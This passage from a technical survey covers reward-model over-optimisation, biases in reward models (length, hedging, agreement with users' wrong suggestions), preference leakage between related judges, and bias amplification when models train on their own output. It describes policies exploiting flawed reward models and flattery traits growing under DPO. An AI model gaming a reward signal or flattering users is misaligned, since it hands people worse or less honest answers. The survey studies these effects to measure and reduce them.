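Here $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into the Bradley–Terry probability that the preferred answer wins. If that answer scores one point higher than the other, the probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31, compared with 27% and 1.31 if it scores one point lower.

The labels show which answer someone preferred, but not why. If the better answers in the data are also longer, a reward model that scores length fits the labels as well as one that scores quality. Only pairs in which the better answer is shorter can separate the two. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) also mention, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, that people sometimes choose answers that only appear to give them what they want. A reward model that predicted every label correctly would reproduce those mistakes.

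### Why the best of many samples disappoints

Suppose an answer's true quality $X$ and the reward model's error $Z$ are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The developer sees only the score $X+Z$, draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The expected quality of an answer with score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid X+Z=s]=s\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)} ,$$

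which in this case is $s/2$. On average, half of the winner's score is quality and half is lucky error. As $n$ grows, the winning score rises, and so does the amount by which it overstates the quality.

| Samples drawn | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | True quality if one answer in 100 fools the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.21 |
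| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | −0.35 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | −2.00 |

With this kind of noise, true quality grows more slowly than the score but never falls. Errors concentrated among the highest-scoring answers can make true quality fall. In the last column, a different reward model scores ordinary answers exactly but gives the highest score to a rare kind of bad answer whose true quality is −2. The chance that a batch contains such an answer is 15% for a batch of 16 and 63% for a batch of 100, so a developer who uses larger batches ends up with worse answers.

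### How much pressure a learned reward can take

Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall, known as reward over-optimisation, in language models from the GPT-3 series. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on them. They then optimised against the smaller models and took the large model's score as the true one.

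Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised model and the starting one. For best-of-$n$ selection, the true score followed

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with up to 1,000 samples per prompt and then tested its predictions with up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike any the reward model saw in training.

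Some methods train a model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation in these methods too. Adding a correction for length did not reduce it and may have made it worse.

A more recent study measures how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that in a simplified setting the gain in true reward is at most

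$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward, $K$ the permitted divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term reflects the fact that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers. The labels carry no information about any other answer, so the best a developer can do is find the best of those $2M$, and the maximum of many normal values grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number.

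Their experiments again used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used them to select the best of up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in peak true reward, while $\sqrt{M}$ explained 80.3%. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%.

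The slow growth is well supported, but its exact form is less certain. A plain $\log M$ fits almost as well for the smallest reward model (99.0%), but significantly worse for the larger ones when the labels contain no noise. The experiment also increased the number of prompts, from two to 1,000, along with the number of comparisons, so it cannot separate their effects. Aouad and colleagues located each peak using the large reward model as a stand-in for the true reward, which developers can't observe.

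### Biases in current reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models. Three were from the Skywork family, including the one that then led RewardBench 2, a general reward-model benchmark. The fourth came from the Allen Institute for AI, and the fifth was an older model based on DeBERTa, a smaller type of network.

For length, they paired a wrong answer to a school math problem with a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words), and then with a wordy version of that correct answer (about 480 words). For hedging, they added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers. For agreement with the user, they took questions on which the reward model scored the correct answer highest and added a wrong suggestion from the user to the prompt.

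| Reward model | Correct answer beats wrong one | Wordy correct answer beats wrong one | Accuracy lost when the correct answer hedges | Sides with the user's wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58% |
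| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 31% |

The older model rewards length so strongly that it favours wordy correct answers even though it can't otherwise tell right answers from wrong ones. The four newer models favour shorter answers. Their developers curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect. The size of the effect is less certain, because a small language model wrote the wordy versions and any mistakes it introduced would also lower the scores.

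The order of the options also affects how accurate reward models are. When the researchers moved the correct answer among four positions in a multiple-choice question, the standard deviation of accuracy across positions ranged from 0.8 to 27.7 points, depending on the reward model and the question set. When they listed the options in a sentence, the older model favoured the last option and the newer ones generally favoured the first.

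The bias towards particular writing styles is weaker. Fein and colleagues measured how probable each text was under one language model compared with nine others, then correlated this with the reward. The average correlation was about 0.1 in absolute value. For individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, which corresponds to 4–16% of the variation in how the reward model ranks answers. A high correlation doesn't prove that the reward model is responding to style alone, since some language models may also write better answers.

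### A repair that works for simple biases

Fein and colleagues' repair changes the reward model's internal representation of an answer, a list of numbers $h$ from which the final layer computes the score. They collect representations of examples with a feature, such as wordiness, and of matching examples without it. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $v$. They then remove that direction from every new representation:

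$$h_{\text{new}}=h-(v^\top h)\,v .$$

The final layer can no longer respond to anything that varies only along $v$. This requires a few hundred examples and no retraining.

The correction worked well for hedging, where the average loss of accuracy fell to less than two points in every reward model. For length, AllenAI-Llama-8B scored the wordy correct answer above the wrong one 75.5% of the time, up from 56.2%, but Skywork-Llama-8B barely changed. None of these repairs lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 by more than a point. The length correction removed most of the link between reward and length, but when the repaired models selected the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems, average accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

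The hedging repair also removed useful information. Before it, the newer reward models nearly always scored a direct correct answer above a hedged one when they could identify the correct answer. Afterwards they did so only 56–77% of the time, depending on the model and the question set. A related test checked whether reward models give higher scores for high stated confidence only when the answer is correct. The full-strength repair raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Developers therefore have to tune the repair's strength separately for each reward model.

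The method failed for agreement with the user. On one set of questions, it reduced how often Skywork-Qwen-8B favored wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But it also reduced how often a correct suggestion helped on questions the reward model had got wrong by itself, from 57.0% to 16.8%. On the mathematics questions, AllenAI-Llama-8B became worse on both measures. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement and correctness are too entangled in the models' representations for a single direction to separate them. They expect the same problem with style.

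### When correcting one bias strengthens another

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows that even when a correction removes the bias it targets, training may then exploit another bias more heavily. This can happen when the features involved are correlated in the model's answers.

Suppose a reward model gives one point for each standard deviation of length and one for each standard deviation of expressed confidence. Longer answers tend to hedge more, so let the correlation between the two features be −0.5. If the features are normally distributed, training with a drift penalty of strength $\beta$ shifts their averages by

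$$\Delta=\frac{1}{\beta}\,\Sigma g ,$$

where $g$ lists the points per feature and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features. With $\beta=1$, the shifts in standard deviations are:

| Points for length | Points for confidence | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| −1 | 1 | −1.5 | +1.5 |

Longer answers hedge more, so the reward for length had been limiting the rise in confidence. Removing that reward doubles the rise, and penalising length triples it.

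A developer who checks the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers will miss this side effect, which appears only in the trained model's answers. The correction looks like a complete success on the fixed set because the weight on length is now zero and the weight on confidence hasn't changed. Lamparth and colleagues prove that identical results on a fixed test set are compatible with a clean success, a success with side effects, a substitution of one bias for another, or an overcorrection, depending on the model the developer then trains. This is true even if the developer knows the true reward of every test answer.

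To distinguish these outcomes, the developer has to train with and without the correction and compare the new answers on true reward and on the other features that might have changed. The proof that this is sufficient adds little, since those measurements define the outcomes. The proof also covers only the features the developer thought to measure.

In their main experiment, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning with the Skywork-Llama-8B reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens of length. They ran each setting four times. Between no penalty and the largest one:

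| Measure | No length penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, and neither did the tendency to give in to users. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the changes in both.

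The loss of accuracy is much larger than the rise in confidence, and the experiment does not show that one caused the other. Shorter answers may leave out reasoning that the model needs. The penalty was also fixed rather than matched to a measured bias, and this reward model already undervalued wordy answers in the mathematics test. The result is good evidence that a length penalty can do hidden damage, but weaker evidence that the pressure moved from length to confidence.

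Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases. None reported enough to rule out substitution. Twelve showed an improvement in the trained model's answers without tracking the other features, and five had at least one setting in which true reward fell. One of those five works, an earlier length correction, had reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across all prompts. Selection takes place among answers to the same prompt, and there four of the five reward models ended up penalising length, three of them more strongly than they had originally favoured or penalised it. The correction from *One Bias After Another* did better, improving results for four of five reward models, though the two papers share several authors.

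### Judges related to the generator

Many developers use a general language model as the judge, and the same model or another one to write the training data. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when the judge is related to the model that wrote the data. A model trained on the data picks up its style, and a related judge may reward that style. This extends a model's preference for its own text to text from models trained on its output.

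The researchers count three relationships between the judge and the model that generated the training data. The two can be the same model, one can inherit from the other (through fine-tuning or by training on its output), or they can belong to the same family, such as different versions of GPT. In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned a separate student model on each set of answers, and the three original models then judged the students against each other.

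The leakage score is based on how far a student's win rate from its related judge exceeds the average of its win rates from both judges, as a fraction of that average. If the related judge gives a student a 60% win rate and the other judge gives it 40%, the average is 50% and the excess is 10 points, or 20% of the average. The score for a pair of students is the mean of their two excesses. The table shows results for students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, with the equivalent win rates for evenly matched students.

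| Relationship between judge and author | Leakage score | Win rate from related judge / other judge |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% | 62% / 38% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% | 60% / 40% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 22.3% | 61% / 39% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% | 54% / 46% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% | 51% / 49% |

The effect was close to zero between the students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, even though each judge had generated the training data for one of the students. All the large scores involve Gemini 1.5, so some of the effect may come from that model's style or preferences. The score measures how much two judges disagree, so it can't show which of them is right.

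There is more direct evidence that style plays a part. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep their content, the leakage score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, so asking a judge to identify them is no safeguard. Leakage grew with the share of the author's text in the training data, with no safe threshold, and was weakest for questions with definite answers, such as mathematics. The models are now old, and the experiments used the judges for evaluation rather than filtering. But a filter with the same preference would favour the related author's style in every round of a loop.

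### Weighing the remedies

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and uses the average or a more cautious combination. Averaging reduces errors that the models make independently. In the example with normal noise and 100 samples, a single reward model selects an answer with an average quality of 1.77. Four models with independent errors would raise this to 2.24. If the models share half of their error variance, four reach only 1.97, and adding more cannot raise the average above 2.05. Current reward models do share errors, since all four of the newer ones that Fein and colleagues tested undervalued hedged and wordy answers. Eisenstein and colleagues, in a 2023 study cited by Aouad and colleagues, concluded that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward models but do not eliminate it.

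Fresh human labels address the cause that Gao and colleagues consider most important, because people judge the kind of answers the model now produces. Under their formula for reinforcement learning, splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, adds

$$\beta d\log k$$

to the final true score. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four. This is a calculation, not an experiment, and it assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first. New labels also don't remove mistakes that people make consistently. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, found that a model's own outputs can carry a bias into the preference data used to train its reward model, and that retraining the reward model reduced the bias only at a cost in quality.

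Ordinary preference training penalizes drift from the starting model, which keeps the model where the reward model is more reliable. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like stopping early, since the true score at any given distance from the starting model was the same with or without it. They warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. The penalty is still useful when a developer can't measure true quality often enough to stop at the right moment. According to Aouad and colleagues, the permitted divergence should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons justify an increase of about 2.3. In a self-training loop, the developer also has to measure drift from the original model, since small permitted steps add up over rounds.

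Using an unrelated judge is the simplest protection against preference leakage, though the drop from 23.6% to 2.8% suggests that even a distantly related judge is much safer than the same model. It is hard to check whether models are related, because developers rarely disclose whose output they trained on. If no unrelated judge is available, a developer can calibrate the existing one on held-out examples. In tests against human judgements, calibration reduced the gap between errors in favour of GPT-4's student models and errors against them from 17.8 to 7.3 points. Instructing the judge to be fair did not help.

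## Using filters and rewards to counter bias

A bias is a measurable gap between what a model produces and a stated target. In the test data for *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026), a set of professional biographies, about 91% of the nurses are women. If a model makes 97% of its nurses women, the gap is 6 percentage points when the target is the data and 47 when the target is equal numbers of women and men. A gap from the data is called a statistical skew, while a gap from a standard people chose for social reasons is a social bias. A model can have a social bias even if it reproduces its data exactly.

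A filter can correct either kind of bias once someone has specified a target and can measure how far the output is from it. How much correction a training loop needs depends on how much it amplifies the bias on its own.

### How a skew grows

A loop doesn't have to amplify a skew. If a model reproduces the frequencies in its training data, and the developer samples from it without adjusting the probabilities, a 60/40 split stays at 60/40 on average, although chance can still move it. A low temperature changes this. Temperature $T$ raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales, so for a choice between two options the odds after $t$ rounds are

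$$\text{odds}_t=(\text{odds}_0)^{(1/T)^t}.$$

With $T=0.8$, a 60/40 split becomes 62/38 after one round, 78/22 after five and 98/2 after ten. If the model always picks the most likely option, the split becomes 100/0 after one round.

Real models also copy imperfectly. Suppose each model's output overshoots the skew in its training data by at most $\delta$ percentage points, and real data makes up a share $r$ of every training set. If $d_t$ is how far the training set has drifted from the real data, then

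$$d_{t+1}\le(1-r)(d_t+\delta),\qquad\text{so}\quad d_t\le\frac{(1-r)\,\delta}{r},$$

and the output never drifts by more than $\delta/r$. With an overshoot of 2 points, the limit is 4 points if half the data is real and 20 points if a tenth is. With no real data there is no such limit, and the skew can grow by 2 points every round. A well-calibrated sampler, one with a small $\delta$, therefore limits amplification but doesn't replace real data.

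*Bias Amplification* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) cites Taori and Hashimoto (2022) and Wyllie and colleagues (2024) for the finding that classifiers trained on synthetic data increasingly favour certain labels.

### Biographies: a gap that rises early

Proskurina and colleagues tested whether a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, becomes more stereotyped about occupations when it trains on biographies it has written. They started with 27,752 human-written biographies, the same number for each of 28 professions. After training on these, the model produced synthetic biographies by either continuing the first 30 tokens of a real one or writing a new one after seeing three real examples.

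To measure bias, they showed the model held-out human biographies and had it choose between the right profession and a fixed alternative, such as nurse or physician. For profession $c$, let $\text{TPR}_{c,m}$ and $\text{TPR}_{c,f}$ be the shares of men and women whose profession it identified correctly. The equal-opportunity gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{28}\sum_{c}\left(\text{TPR}_{c,m}-\text{TPR}_{c,f}\right)^2}.$$

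The gap is zero when the model recognises men and women equally well in every profession. After the first training on human biographies, the gap was 13.2 points and the model scored 42.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Rounds in the table are numbered from that point.

| Data and training in later rounds | Gap after one round | Gap after four rounds | MMLU after four rounds |
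|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies | 12.6 | 12.6 | 34.6% |
| Own continuations, training the same model further | 15.8 | 20.4 | 33.8% |
| Own new biographies, training the same model further | 16.4 | 13.9 | 26.9% |
| Own continuations, fresh start each round | 17.5 | 18.3 | 39.3% |
| Own new biographies, fresh start each round | 16.4 | 19.7 | 39.4% |

The top two rows are the most useful comparison. Both models went through the same number of training rounds and lost almost the same amount of general ability, but their gaps ended up nearly 8 points apart. Repeated training can explain the fall in MMLU, which also happened with human text, but not the rise in the gap.

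The gap also rose before MMLU fell. In both settings that used continuations, one synthetic round added 2.7 to 4.3 points to the gap while the MMLU score stayed within 0.2 points of its starting value. Proskurina and colleagues therefore propose the gap as an early warning of collapse. They also note that perplexity kept improving. This is weak evidence that the model was otherwise healthy, because they computed perplexity on each round's own training data, and a model easily predicts its own text.

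Attorneys and nurses account for about two thirds of the rise in squared gaps between the first human round and the fifth synthetic one, when the same model kept training on its own continuations. The difference in recognition rates between men and women grew from 21 to 49 points in favour of men for attorneys, and from 9 to 43 points in favour of women for nurses. Since the alternatives were "paralegal" and "physician", the model was increasingly mistaking female attorneys for paralegals and male nurses for physicians. This looks like a familiar stereotype growing stronger, whereas the differences for other professions fluctuated without a clear trend. For the profession of model, the difference went from 7 points in favour of men to 21 in favour of women and back to 24 in favour of men.

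The experiment used one small model, with no repeated runs. With human data alone, the gap varied between 11.3 and 13.2, which gives some idea of the random variation. All 20 measurements after synthetic training were above that range. The other bias tests gave conflicting results. In the same runs on continuations, the model's score doubled on a measure of how strongly its probabilities depend on gender, but its preference for stereotyped sentences over neutral counterparts ended slightly lower than it began.

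A smaller gap isn't always an improvement, since a model that guessed every profession at random would have no gap. In the third row of the table, the gap peaked at 18.8 points after two rounds and fell to 13.5 after five. Between those rounds, the share of biographies for which the model chose the right profession also fell, from 79% to 72%, and its MMLU score dropped from 38.8% to 24.6%, about what guessing among four options would give.

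### Traits that mostly stay where they are

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) They fine-tuned models on examples of one of seven traits, then trained each new model on its predecessor's output. The traits included superstitious optimism, flattery of the user, contempt for humanity, a mystical tone and pessimism about Nvidia's shares. GPT-4o-mini scored each trait's strength from 1 to 100. A run counted as amplification if, in the fourth round or later, the score was at least 15 points higher than the first trained model's.

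When models wrote free-form documents and every round restarted from the original model, 12 of 270 runs met this definition. Amplification also depended on small details. In the chat version, superstitious optimism grew when the first model had trained on 24 examples and each later round used 30 or 40 samples. With 26 examples, the trait almost disappeared by the sixth round. With hundreds of samples per round, traits persisted but did not grow, in one case for 20 rounds. In the rare runs where a trait did grow, the text usually degraded too, and the most "lucky" chat model ended up answering mostly in emojis.

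The exception was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Roe and colleagues always labelled the newest model's response as the preferred one and the original model's as the other. Traits often grew until they could go no further when each round continued from the previous model, but mostly did not when each round restarted from the original model.

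The amount of data can't explain why these results differ from those of the biography experiment. The seeded traits were amplified with about 30 samples but not with more, while the gap in the biographies grew with nearly 28,000 samples per round. Restarting doesn't explain the difference either, since that gap also grew with fresh starts.

The difference in what the two studies measured probably matters more. A trait score averages over all responses, and small changes fall below the 15-point threshold. The equal-opportunity gap compares how well a model treats two groups, so it can grow even if the average response looks the same. The biographies also contain the association being tested, between gender and occupation, whereas Roe and colleagues' chat models answered everyday questions about work, health and personal problems.

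The findings are also closer to each other than the titles suggest. With fresh starts and continuations, the gap in the biographies rose from 13.2 to 17.5 points in the first synthetic round and was 17.9 after the fifth. A mostly one-off increase of this size is still a concern for developers, but it is different from a bias that compounds indefinitely.

### Political slant in generated news

A third test used news articles. Wang, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 1,518 American articles, a third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then rewrote the set by predicting every article 64 tokens at a time, and the researchers trained the next version on the result. They used a classifier to measure the political slant of the output.

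Before any fine-tuning, 46.8% of GPT-2's articles leaned right. Training on the balanced human articles raised this to 53.7%, and training on synthetic articles raised it further, to a peak of 67.6% in the sixth generation. The centrist share stayed near 35%, so almost no left-leaning articles can have remained. The model always chose the most likely next token, which amplifies any existing bias, so the experiment can't show how much of the increase would have occurred with ordinary sampling.

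Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) found in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* that bias still grew when they sampled training data at a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unadjusted. In their loop, users whom the model serves badly gradually leave, so it receives fewer prompts from them. They simulated this by cutting one political side's share of the news prompts from 40% to 22% over three rounds. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B wrote right-leaning continuations of articles from a balanced test set. The target is 50%.

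| Training data | At the start | After three rounds, training the same model further | After three rounds, restarting each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 55.9% | 59.8% | 60.9% |
| Model's own text | 55.9% | 71.4% | 64.9% |

The changing mix of prompts raised the slant somewhat even with human text. The model's own text added another 12 points with continued training but only 4 with restarts. Users leaving may not have made the loop worse, though. In a test with Llama-2-7B, the slant reached 74.0% when one group's share fell, 74.6% when the shares stayed fixed but the prompts were new each round, and 70.6% when the loop reused the same prompts.

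The measure may also exaggerate the shift. The models generated the test articles by always picking the most likely token, so a small change in probability can flip a whole article from one side to the other.

Keeping old data helped less with slant than with quality. The first version of the GPT-2 paper concluded that preserving real articles and accumulating data mitigated both bias amplification and model collapse. But a later version reported that preservation worked when the model started from the balanced set and failed to stop a centrist bias from growing when it started from centrist articles alone. This is unsurprising, because the preserved articles were then centrist too. Wang, Cai and colleagues likewise found that accumulation slowed the growth of political slant without reversing it.

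Wang, Wu and colleagues argue from their GPT-2 study that bias amplification and collapse have different causes, partly because the two correlate with largely different neurons. The neuron evidence is weaker than the behavioural results, which show that slant can keep growing when text quality holds up. The team tested 9,216 neurons at the 5% level, so about 460 would pass by chance for each phenomenon, and two sets of chance findings would hardly overlap. The published version (2025) adds simulations in which bias intensifies without any sampling error.

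### Filtering towards a target

If a developer knows the current split and the desired one, rejection sampling can turn one into the other exactly. This is the statistical method of that name, which accepts samples at random with chosen probabilities, and not the practice of keeping only correct answers. Let $q(x)$ be the probability with which the model generates a kind of output $x$, and $p(x)$ its target probability. The filter accepts each sample with probability

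$$a(x)=\frac{p(x)}{M\,q(x)},\qquad M=\max_x\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

Dividing by $M$ keeps every acceptance probability at or below 1. The probability that the model generates a sample of kind $x$ and the filter accepts it is $q(x)a(x)=p(x)/M$. These probabilities add up to $1/M$ over all kinds, so the filter keeps $1/M$ of what the model generates, and the share of kind $x$ among accepted samples is exactly $p(x)$.

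Suppose a model's output splits 80/20 between two kinds and the target is 50/50. The ratios of target to generated probability are 0.625 and 2.5, so $M=2.5$. The filter accepts all of the minority and $0.625/2.5=25\%$ of the majority. Out of 1,000 samples, it keeps 200 of each kind, or 40% overall. The cost grows quickly as the minority gets rarer:

| Generated split | Majority samples accepted | Samples kept overall | Samples needed for 10,000 kept |
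|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 | 25% | 40% | 25,000 |
| 91/9 (women and men among nurses) | 10% | 18% | 56,000 |
| 99.9/0.1 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 5 million |

No acceptance rule can recover a kind of output that the model never generates, so it is best to correct a skew early, before repeated training makes minority outputs rare.

The acceptance rates must also change from round to round. If the next model learns the balanced set and generates 50/50, a filter that still accepts only a quarter of the old majority turns its output into 20/80. One more round makes it 6/94. A fixed preference for the minority is another fixed reward, and repeatedly selecting by a fixed reward pushes the output to an extreme. The loop stays at the target only if the developer measures $q$ again each round.

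None of the amplification studies described above tested this exact method. Proskurina and colleagues balanced the number of biographies per profession, but not the number of men and women within each profession, and they say filtering could substantially change their results. Balancing gender would be a natural next experiment, but it might not close the gap they found, since equal numbers of male and female nurses don't guarantee that the model recognises both equally well.

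### When the bias detector is wrong

The filter needs a label for each sample, majority or minority, which usually comes from a classifier. Suppose the classifier mislabels 10% of each group. A true 80/20 split then looks like 74/26. To balance the labels, a developer accepts every sample labelled minority and 35% of those labelled majority. The kept set appears to be 50/50 but is really 64/36. If the true split is 99/1, the set that appears balanced is really 96/4, because 92% of the samples labelled minority belong to the majority.

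A developer who has measured the error rates on a hand-labelled sample can adjust the filter for them. In the 80/20 case, accepting 14% of the samples labelled majority, instead of 35%, gives a true 50/50 split. In the 99/1 case, no acceptance rate works, because even the samples labelled minority mostly belong to the majority. Rare kinds therefore need a much more accurate detector, as well as more samples.

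In a loop, the kind of error the classifier makes determines where the model ends up. If it errs equally in both directions, a second round of filtering brings the true split from 64/36 to 55/45, and further rounds bring it close to even. If it instead misses 20% of minority samples and never mislabels a majority one, the loop settles where the classifier's labels are evenly split, which is at a true minority share of 62.5%. The classifier acts here like a biased verifier, and its error rates determine the loop's knowledge centre.

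The political classifiers show how hard it is to know these error rates. The one in the GPT-2 study had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections, with a maximum of 1) of 0.92 on human-written articles, which were labeled by outlet rather than individually. Its accuracy on machine-written text, some of it repetitive, could be quite different. If a developer used such a classifier both to filter and to test, its errors would also make the correction look better than it was.

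### Rewards that count bias

With a reward, a developer can combine a measure of bias with other qualities and keep the best of several samples. Wang, Cai and colleagues tried this on the news task and on a test of whether models prefer creative or factual writing. The model wrote four or more responses to each prompt, and each response $y$ to prompt $x$ received the reward

$$R(x,y)=r_1(x,y)+3\,r_2(x,y).$$

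For news, $r_1$ is a fluency score between 0 and 1, and $r_2$ is $+1$ if the response is similar enough to the human-written continuation of the same article and $-1$ if it isn't. Responses that pass the similarity test therefore score between 3 and 4, and those that fail score between −3 and −2. Fluency affects the ranking only among responses with the same test result. The method also generates more candidates for the disadvantaged group's prompts and keeps more of them, which counteracts the shrinking of that group.

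This combination reduced slant in news more than accumulation or any of three simpler filters, both with restarts and with continued training. On the writing test it came second to accumulation, which did almost as well as real data. One of the simpler filters added four scores, including one from the political classifier, and picked at random from the responses with a positive total. A slanted response could pass by doing well on the other three, which may be one reason this filter worked less well. If a bias must not exceed some level, setting a separate limit on it is safer than including it as one score in a total.

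The reward uses a human-written continuation for each news prompt, though no political labels. Its success therefore doesn't show that a developer could do without human text, and the same is true of the oracle that selected news summaries. Similarity is also an imperfect proxy for slant, because two articles about the same event can share most of their vocabulary and take opposite sides.

A reward that ignores bias can still strengthen or weaken it. In an earlier example, a reward for a classifier's confidence skewed the proportions of image classes even though it wasn't based on any particular class. When Wang, Cai and colleagues used DPO with fluency as the only criterion, the share of right-leaning news fell slightly over three rounds of continued training, from 63.1% to 61.3%, while fluency improved. Roe and colleagues also used DPO, but in their work traits grew. The preferences explain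 this difference better than the algorithm does. A preference for the newest model's responses over the original's rewards whatever distinguishes the two models, which is mainly the trait. A preference for fluent responses strengthens a slant only if the slanted responses are also more fluent.

### Choosing what to correct

With any of these methods, the developer still has to choose the target. For nurses' biographies, the target could be 91% women (the share in the data), 50% women, or equal recognition of men and women, whatever their shares. Meeting one of these goals can leave the others unmet. For political news, 50% right-leaning output seems neutral only because the test set contains equal numbers of left- and right-leaning articles. If the target also includes centrist outlets, as in the GPT-2 study, the neutral share is one third.

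The gap in performance between groups can shrink even as overall performance gets worse. In a third task, Wang, Cai and colleagues trained models on their own solutions to school exam problems and olympiad problems. Over successive rounds, the accuracy gap between the easy and hard sets shrank, but overall accuracy fell. A filter that rewarded a small gap would have scored this as an improvement. Developers who limit the gap between groups therefore also need to set a minimum level of performance for each group.

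A filter also doesn't correct attributes that its target leaves out. Rejection sampling on gender changes how many nurses are men, but not how the model describes male or female nurses. If the model makes most male nurses supervisors, most male nurses in the balanced set will be supervisors too. Balancing several attributes separately isn't enough, because a set can be half women and half people over 50 and still contain no woman over 50. The developer could filter on combinations, but ten attributes with two values each have 1,024 combinations, and the one that is rarest relative to its target determines the acceptance rate for the whole set. Correcting the targeted attributes may even strengthen one that isn't targeted, as happened when a penalty on length made answers more confident.

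## What checking samples one at a time misses

A filter that checks samples one at a time finds only faults visible in a single sample, such as a wrong answer. It can't detect whether rare cases are missing from the whole set, so ten thousand copies of one correct answer would all pass a correctness check. Generated data can also carry traces of the model that produced it, which nobody can see by reading the samples.

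### Every sample correct, and a category lost

Suppose a model solves geometry problems with coordinates 90% of the time and with classical constructions the other 10%. All the solutions are correct. A scorer rates them for clarity, and the developer keeps the best-scoring quarter. Scores for both methods are normally distributed with the same spread, but classical solutions score half a standard deviation lower on average.

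After one round, classical solutions make up 5.1% of the kept set. If each new model reproduces the mix in its training data and the scorer stays the same, their share falls to 2.6% after two rounds, 1.3% after three and 0.3% after five. The kept solutions would still pass a correctness check in every round.

Keeping the best quarter of each method's solutions separately would hold the share at 10%. In the first round, this would lower the average score of the kept solutions by only about 0.01 standard deviations, so a developer who filters all the solutions together loses a whole method for almost no gain in quality. The quality score alone is enough to cause this loss, though rare cases can also disappear by chance without a filter, and rewards for correct answers can also narrow the range of solutions.

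### A filter that knows only part of the data

In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026), the filter scores samples by comparing them with real data that covers only part of the true distribution. Hospitals or banks that can't share their records could have this problem. A hospital that rarely treats children might discard realistic synthetic records of children because they don't resemble its own records.

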